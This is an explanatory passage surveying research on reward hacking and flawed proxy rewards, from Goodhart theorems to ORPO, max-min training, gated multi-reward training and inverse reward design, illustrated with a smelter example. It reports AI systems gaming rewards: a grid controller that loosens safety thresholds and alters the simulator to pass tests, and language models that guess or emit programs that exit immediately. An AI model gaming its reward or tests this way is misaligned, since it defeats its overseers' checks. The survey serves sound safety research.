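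Thomas Kwa and colleagues studied this case in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), named after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Developers often train language models on a learned reward with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Kwa and colleagues proved that, if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies can earn an arbitrarily high reward despite this penalty while being no better than the original model. The reward models they measured seemed to have light-tailed errors, so the theorem describes a risk rather than what usually happens.

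### More capable controllers and flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested in 2022 what happens to flawed rewards as controllers become more capable. They used four simulators, for highway traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment and a video game, and wrote a true reward and one or more flawed proxies for each. They distinguished three kinds of flaw:

| Flaw | What is wrong | Example at the smelter |
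|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | The proxy has the right outcomes but the wrong balance between them | A death counts as $5 million instead of $13 million |
| Wrong concept | The proxy uses a different quantity to represent the same goal | Complaints about smoke represent illness |
| Wrong scope | The proxy covers only part of the area or period that matters | Air monitors cover the town but not the next valley |

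They then varied the size of the neural network, the length of training, the precision of the controller's actions and the accuracy of its observations. With five of the nine proxies, more capable controllers scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward. In four of those five cases, the true reward dropped suddenly at some level of capability.

In the traffic simulator, for example, people want short journeys, but the proxy rewards the average speed of all cars. Smaller networks let a self-driving car merge onto the highway, but larger ones stopped it on the ramp because merging slows down the many cars already on the highway. This raised the average speed, but the stopped car never finished its journey. A designer who had tested only the smaller networks would not have seen this failure coming.

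Pan and colleagues chose proxies with known flaws, so five out of nine is weak evidence of how often ordinary rewards fail. Their simulators have since become a standard test for remedies. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) trained controllers on the pandemic reward without a penalty for tightening the rules while infections are low, and evaluated them on the version with that penalty. Even with a safeguard described below, one method raised the proxy reward from −12.0 to −10.6 while the true reward fell from −12.0 to −12.8.

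With the same safeguard, training on the cost of insulin treatment reduced the risk from unhealthy blood sugar by more than a third. A flawed proxy can therefore be useful, but nobody can tell from its score alone whether it is.

### Outcomes left out of the proxy

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, explains how leaving an outcome out of the reward function can lead to very bad results. In their model, people want more of several things, the proxy reward counts only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs among them all. They prove conditions under which continuing to optimise the proxy makes people's total utility arbitrarily low.

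Suppose 10 units of effort can go into production or into a lake. With x units for production, people's utility is ln(x) + ln(10 − x), so each good matters more the scarcer it is. The proxy counts only ln(x):

| Effort for production | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 2.30 | −2.30 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first, because production starts too low. After the halfway point, further optimisation does harm, and the last small gains in production do the most harm. A designer who stopped watching at 5 would think the proxy was fine.

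The theorem assumes that more of one good eventually means less of another. In the wastewater plant that Chen and colleagues simulated, controlling the plant to minimise cost alone also cut greenhouse gas emissions. The conflict the theorem describes begins only when cost and emissions can no longer be reduced together.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can get better results by updating the proxy as they go. This works for the lake, where people can see fish dying and add a term for them, but not for deaths that come 15 years later and that nobody can trace to the smelter.

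### When a proxy can't be hacked

Joar Skalse and colleagues asked in 2022 whether an imperfect proxy can still be safe. They call a proxy unhackable if changing the policy in a way that raises the proxy return never lowers the true return. They prove that, if every policy is allowed, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all policies the same way as the true reward, or when one of the two rewards is constant and so gives no guidance.

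The reason is that a policy's average reward depends only on how often it does each thing. Suppose the smelter has three operating modes, for which the proxy gives 0, 1 and 2 points a day and the true reward 0, 1 and 10. The rankings agree. But the controller can also mix modes:

| Policy | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Third mode on 45% of days, first mode on the rest | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Second mode every day | 1 | 1 |

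Switching from the mixture to the second mode raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, so the proxy is hackable. If the smelter had to choose one mode and keep it, the same proxy would be unhackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that useful unhackable proxies always exist when the set of policies is finite.

Training on a hackable proxy can still end well. A controller that maximises this proxy uses the third mode every day, which is also the best policy under the true reward. Four of Pan and colleagues' nine proxies caused no drop in true reward, although proxies like theirs are almost certainly hackable in this sense. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every possible change of policy, but a designer mostly cares about the changes that training makes.

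### How much information a safe reward needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable system with almost any fixed reward for outcomes will cause a catastrophe, because a safe reward would need more information than any designer could supply.

Their electricity grid example shows the mechanism. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading passes a safety threshold. A system rewarded for few outages loosens the thresholds, then modifies the simulator so that its software still passes the tests. The designer can forbid both tricks after finding them, but there are too many others to list in advance.

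In the simplest version of the theorem, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. A share s of all outcomes is safe, and each outcome has a probability a of being attainable at all. For the system to reach a safe outcome with probability v, the reward must contain at least this many bits of information about what people want:

(1/a) × [v log₂(v/s) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − s))]

The bracketed term is roughly what it takes to identify one safe outcome. Because that outcome may not be attainable, the designer has to identify about 1/a such outcomes.

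For v = 0.9, the result depends greatly on the other two numbers:

| Safe outcomes | Chance that an outcome is attainable | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | About 1 megabyte |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 1 billion | About 4.4 gigabytes |

Both amounts of data fit on a phone. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitively large figure because they assume that the designer needs descriptions of millions or billions of outcomes, and that each description takes terabytes because an outcome is a full record of everything the system will observe.

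This assumption is weakest where outcomes resemble each other. The main theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about any other. But someone who knows that a dead lake is bad can apply this to a billion different records. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes and argue that the designer still needs a long list. However, identifying one group among a trillion takes only about 40 bits, so the total could be far smaller than their example suggests. They leave a fuller treatment of such generalisation to later work and do not test their argument experimentally.

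The theory also describes settings where an untrained system is harmless because it's incompetent, like a robot that falls over. The smelter is different because even a controller that flipped a coin each day would bypass the scrubber half the time and cause an expected 0.365 deaths a year.

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. However little information the designer can supply, some proxy, optimised to the right level, does better than the best policy chosen without any information. The proof requires that some policies chosen without information are better than others, and it doesn't identify the right level of optimisation. In practice, developers stop training early or penalise a system for moving away from its starting policy.

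### Staying near a known policy

Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan turned this practice into a theory in *Correlated Proxies* (2025). They start from a reference policy people already know, such as the way the smelter's operators have run the scrubber. The proxy and the true reward have a correlation r over the situations this policy encounters. An r of 1 means they rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than the reference policy did.

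Their method, occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), maximises

proxy return − σ√(1 − r²) × √χ²

where σ measures how much the proxy varies under the reference policy and χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy departs from it. To calculate χ², take each combination of situation and action, square the change in how often it occurs, divide by how often it occurred before, and add up the results. If the smelter used a filter on 1% of days and the new policy uses it every day, χ² is 0.99²/0.01 + 0.99²/0.99 = 99. If the smelter never used the filter, χ² is infinite.

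Developers of language models usually compare only the probabilities of actions. ORPO also compares the situations that result, because a small change in actions, such as turning a steering wheel slightly further, can lead to entirely new ones.

The correlation can mislead when the optimiser chooses an action that the records don't contain. In the smelter's records, dust and gas always rise and fall together, so a dust-based proxy has a correlation of 1 with the true reward and the weight on the penalty is zero. But if the smelter installs the filter that stops only dust, the proxy undercounts deaths by a factor of more than five if gas does half the harm. The designer has to forbid actions missing from the records or study them separately.

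### Preparing for every proxy with the same correlation

Liu and colleagues don't trust the given proxy, but train the controller against the worst reward function that has correlation r with it. This is called a max-min problem, because the controller maximises its return while an imagined opponent picks the reward that minimises it. Measured in standard deviations of the true reward, the guaranteed gain over the reference policy is

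r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

where P is the gain in the proxy, also in standard deviations. If P = 0.8 and χ² = 1, the guaranteed gain is 0.13 at r = 0.7 and −0.12 at r = 0.5. The change is worth making for certain only if r is above 0.6.

The table gives the true reward in five simulated tasks, where higher is better. In the language-model task, a small reward model served as the proxy and a much larger one as the true reward:

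| Task | Reference policy | ORPO | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 |
| Watering tomatoes | 6.0 | 9.1 | 8.2 |
| Language model | 16.0 | 16.5 | 16.3 |

Max-min beat the reference policy every time, but ORPO did better than max-min in three tasks. ORPO had an advantage because its setting came from a search that used the true reward, which a real designer wouldn't have. Max-min optimises for worst-case rewards and did much better than ORPO against them.

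A variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and searches for the worst weights. It reached −9.9 in the pandemic task, the best result there, and the weights show which parts of the proxy a policy could exploit. Its advantage shrank when the true reward contained features the designer had not listed. Liu and colleagues didn't use it for insulin because choosing the features takes medical knowledge.

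The designer has to choose r, and the choice matters a great deal. These are max-min's true rewards for different assumed values:

| Assumed r | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −750 | −19.3 | −118.3 |
| 0.4 | −733 | −19.2 | −113.5 |
| 0.6 | −1,323 | −13.2 | −95.9 |
| 0.7 | −1,399 | −11.0 | −51.7 |
| 0.9 | −1,337 | −11.1 | −48.2 |

No value in the table beats the reference policy in all three tasks. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate value because 0.3 to 0.4 worked well in the traffic and tomato tasks. The same values gave results far below the reference policy in the pandemic and insulin tasks.

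In theory, the worst-case gain should never be negative, because a controller that finds no guaranteed gain can keep the reference policy, which has a worst-case gain of zero. But even the selected max-min policies for these three tasks had negative worst-case gains, from −1.7 for insulin to −268 for traffic. Training therefore didn't find the best max-min policies, and the theorem guaranteed none of the improvements in the first table, which are experimental results from a handful of simulators.

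If the true outcome is visible for some past decisions, the designer can estimate r from them. With 100 independent decisions and a measured correlation of 0.7, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.58 to 0.79. In the pandemic task, some settings in that range work and others fail. The designer can't make even this estimate for the smelter, because the deaths come too late.

Liu and colleagues chose r by training policies with several values and comparing their worst-case scores, which doesn't require knowing the true outcomes. In the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks, the policy with the best score also beat the reference policy. This is the most useful result for delayed harm, but they acknowledge that nobody has a principled way to choose r when it's unknown. The scores are also not evenly comparable, because a higher r means a smaller set of rewards to guard against.

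### Rewards that compete inside a language model

Errors can also come from adding up rewards that are sound on their own. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, study language models trained on a primary reward, such as a correct answer, together with an auxiliary one, such as a short answer. Their theoretical example has a model that can guess briefly or solve a problem properly:

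| Behaviour | Correct | Short | Average sum of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess briefly | 10% | 100% | 1.10 |
| Solve properly | 91% | 10% | 1.01 |

Guessing has the higher total because brevity is easier than correctness. Li and colleagues prove that GRPO, the training algorithm described earlier, then moves the model towards guessing every time, even if it starts by solving properly in 45% of cases and guessing in 5%. The proof covers any rule that treats the two rewards alike, but only for a simplified problem with three actions and no random variation in training. Whether the result counts as hacking depends on the true reward. It would for someone who wants correct answers nine times as much as short ones, because they would value guessing at 0.19 and solving at 0.83.

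A weight on brevity below 0.9 would fix this example. But if solving the problem properly produced a correct answer only 28% of the time, the weight would have to be below 0.2. That may be why a weight that was safe for one size of model failed for another in the experiments.

The remedy, Trust-Anchored Gating, counts the auxiliary reward only when the primary one is satisfied, as the GDPO experiments did with length. Guessing then scores 0.20, while solving still scores 1.01. To choose the primary reward, the method briefly trains the model on each reward alone and picks the one that changes its behaviour least, on the theory that easily exploited rewards cause large changes. It picked correctness in every setting tested.

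The reported experiments covered mathematics and programming, using Qwen and Llama models of 1.7 to 30 billion parameters. Models trained on summed rewards learned to give a bare guess to earn a brevity reward, or to write programs that exit immediately to earn a speed reward. For one 4-billion-parameter model, at least one of four attempts was correct on 22% of problems with summed rewards and 58% with gating. With gating, its answers were 44% shorter than with training on correctness alone.

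The damage is sometimes smaller. In the GDPO experiments, separate rewards for correctness and length reduced accuracy only slightly, perhaps because the length limit left enough room for a proper solution.

Gating needs a primary result that is available during training. A unit test provides one immediately, but the smelter's designer has only a dust limit, which the filter meets whether or not the gas kills people. Choosing the primary reward by how little it changes behaviour is also doubtful here, because the size of that change doesn't show whether money or lives matter more.

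### Reading the written reward as evidence

All these methods start from the reward that the designer wrote. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat it as evidence about what the designer wanted in the situations she had in mind. They assume that

P(written reward | true reward) is proportional to e^(β × V)

where V is the true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in those situations, and β (beta) says how good the designer is at writing rewards. Suppose her true reward makes a bypass day worth $1,331 less than a scrubber day, as in an earlier section. If β is 1 per $1,000, she is e^1.331 ≈ 3.8 times as likely to write a reward that runs the scrubber as one that bypasses it. Bayes' rule then turns this around and gives the probability of each true reward after seeing the written one.

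The two models of the dust-only filter, one with harm from gas and one without, give the same results for the smelter's past, so the written reward is equally likely under both. If the models were equally probable at the start, they still are, even though the designer wrote only about dust. A controller that plans for the worse case, in which gas does harm, therefore runs the scrubber.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer wrote a reward for a world of dirt, grass and target cells, and the robot then entered a world where 5% of the cells were lava. A robot that took the reward literally often drove through the lava, while one that used inverse reward design mostly avoided it. Inverse reward design also worked when the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements per cell. All methods did much worse when a classifier first sorted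 each cell into one of the three known types, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target.

Planning for the worst case also makes a robot avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold. It also requires a zero point, and the choice of zero point can determine which option the robot picks. At the smelter, the scrubber was the zero point and the filter's worst result was −$2,638, so the controller used the scrubber. If the filter is the zero point, the scrubber's worst result is −$6,055 and the controller uses the filter. The designer therefore has to decide which option is the safe default before using the method.

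Inverse reward design doesn't need to observe the true outcome, so it suits delayed harm better than methods that depend on a measured correlation. But it assumes that the written reward produces good results in the situations the designer considered. In Lavaland, the designer could check this by watching the robot. The smelter's designer can't see late deaths even on ordinary bypass days, so if the dose-response model is wrong, the method will treat her mistake as evidence of what she wanted. The method also needs some measurement that distinguishes the new situation from the old ones. If no instrument detects the gas and the controller has no record of the filter being installed, the method can't tell a filter day from a clean one.

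Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, proposes reducing a reward wherever several value estimates disagree or people rate the same action differently. Singha claims up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking in simulations with artificial raters. The method assumes that the reward is most wrong where disagreement is greatest. If every estimate at the smelter comes from the same dust model, they will all show the filter as safe, even if that model is wrong.

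Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the uncertainty to be most useful for deciding what to ask the designer next. At the smelter, the question would be whether the gas is dangerous.
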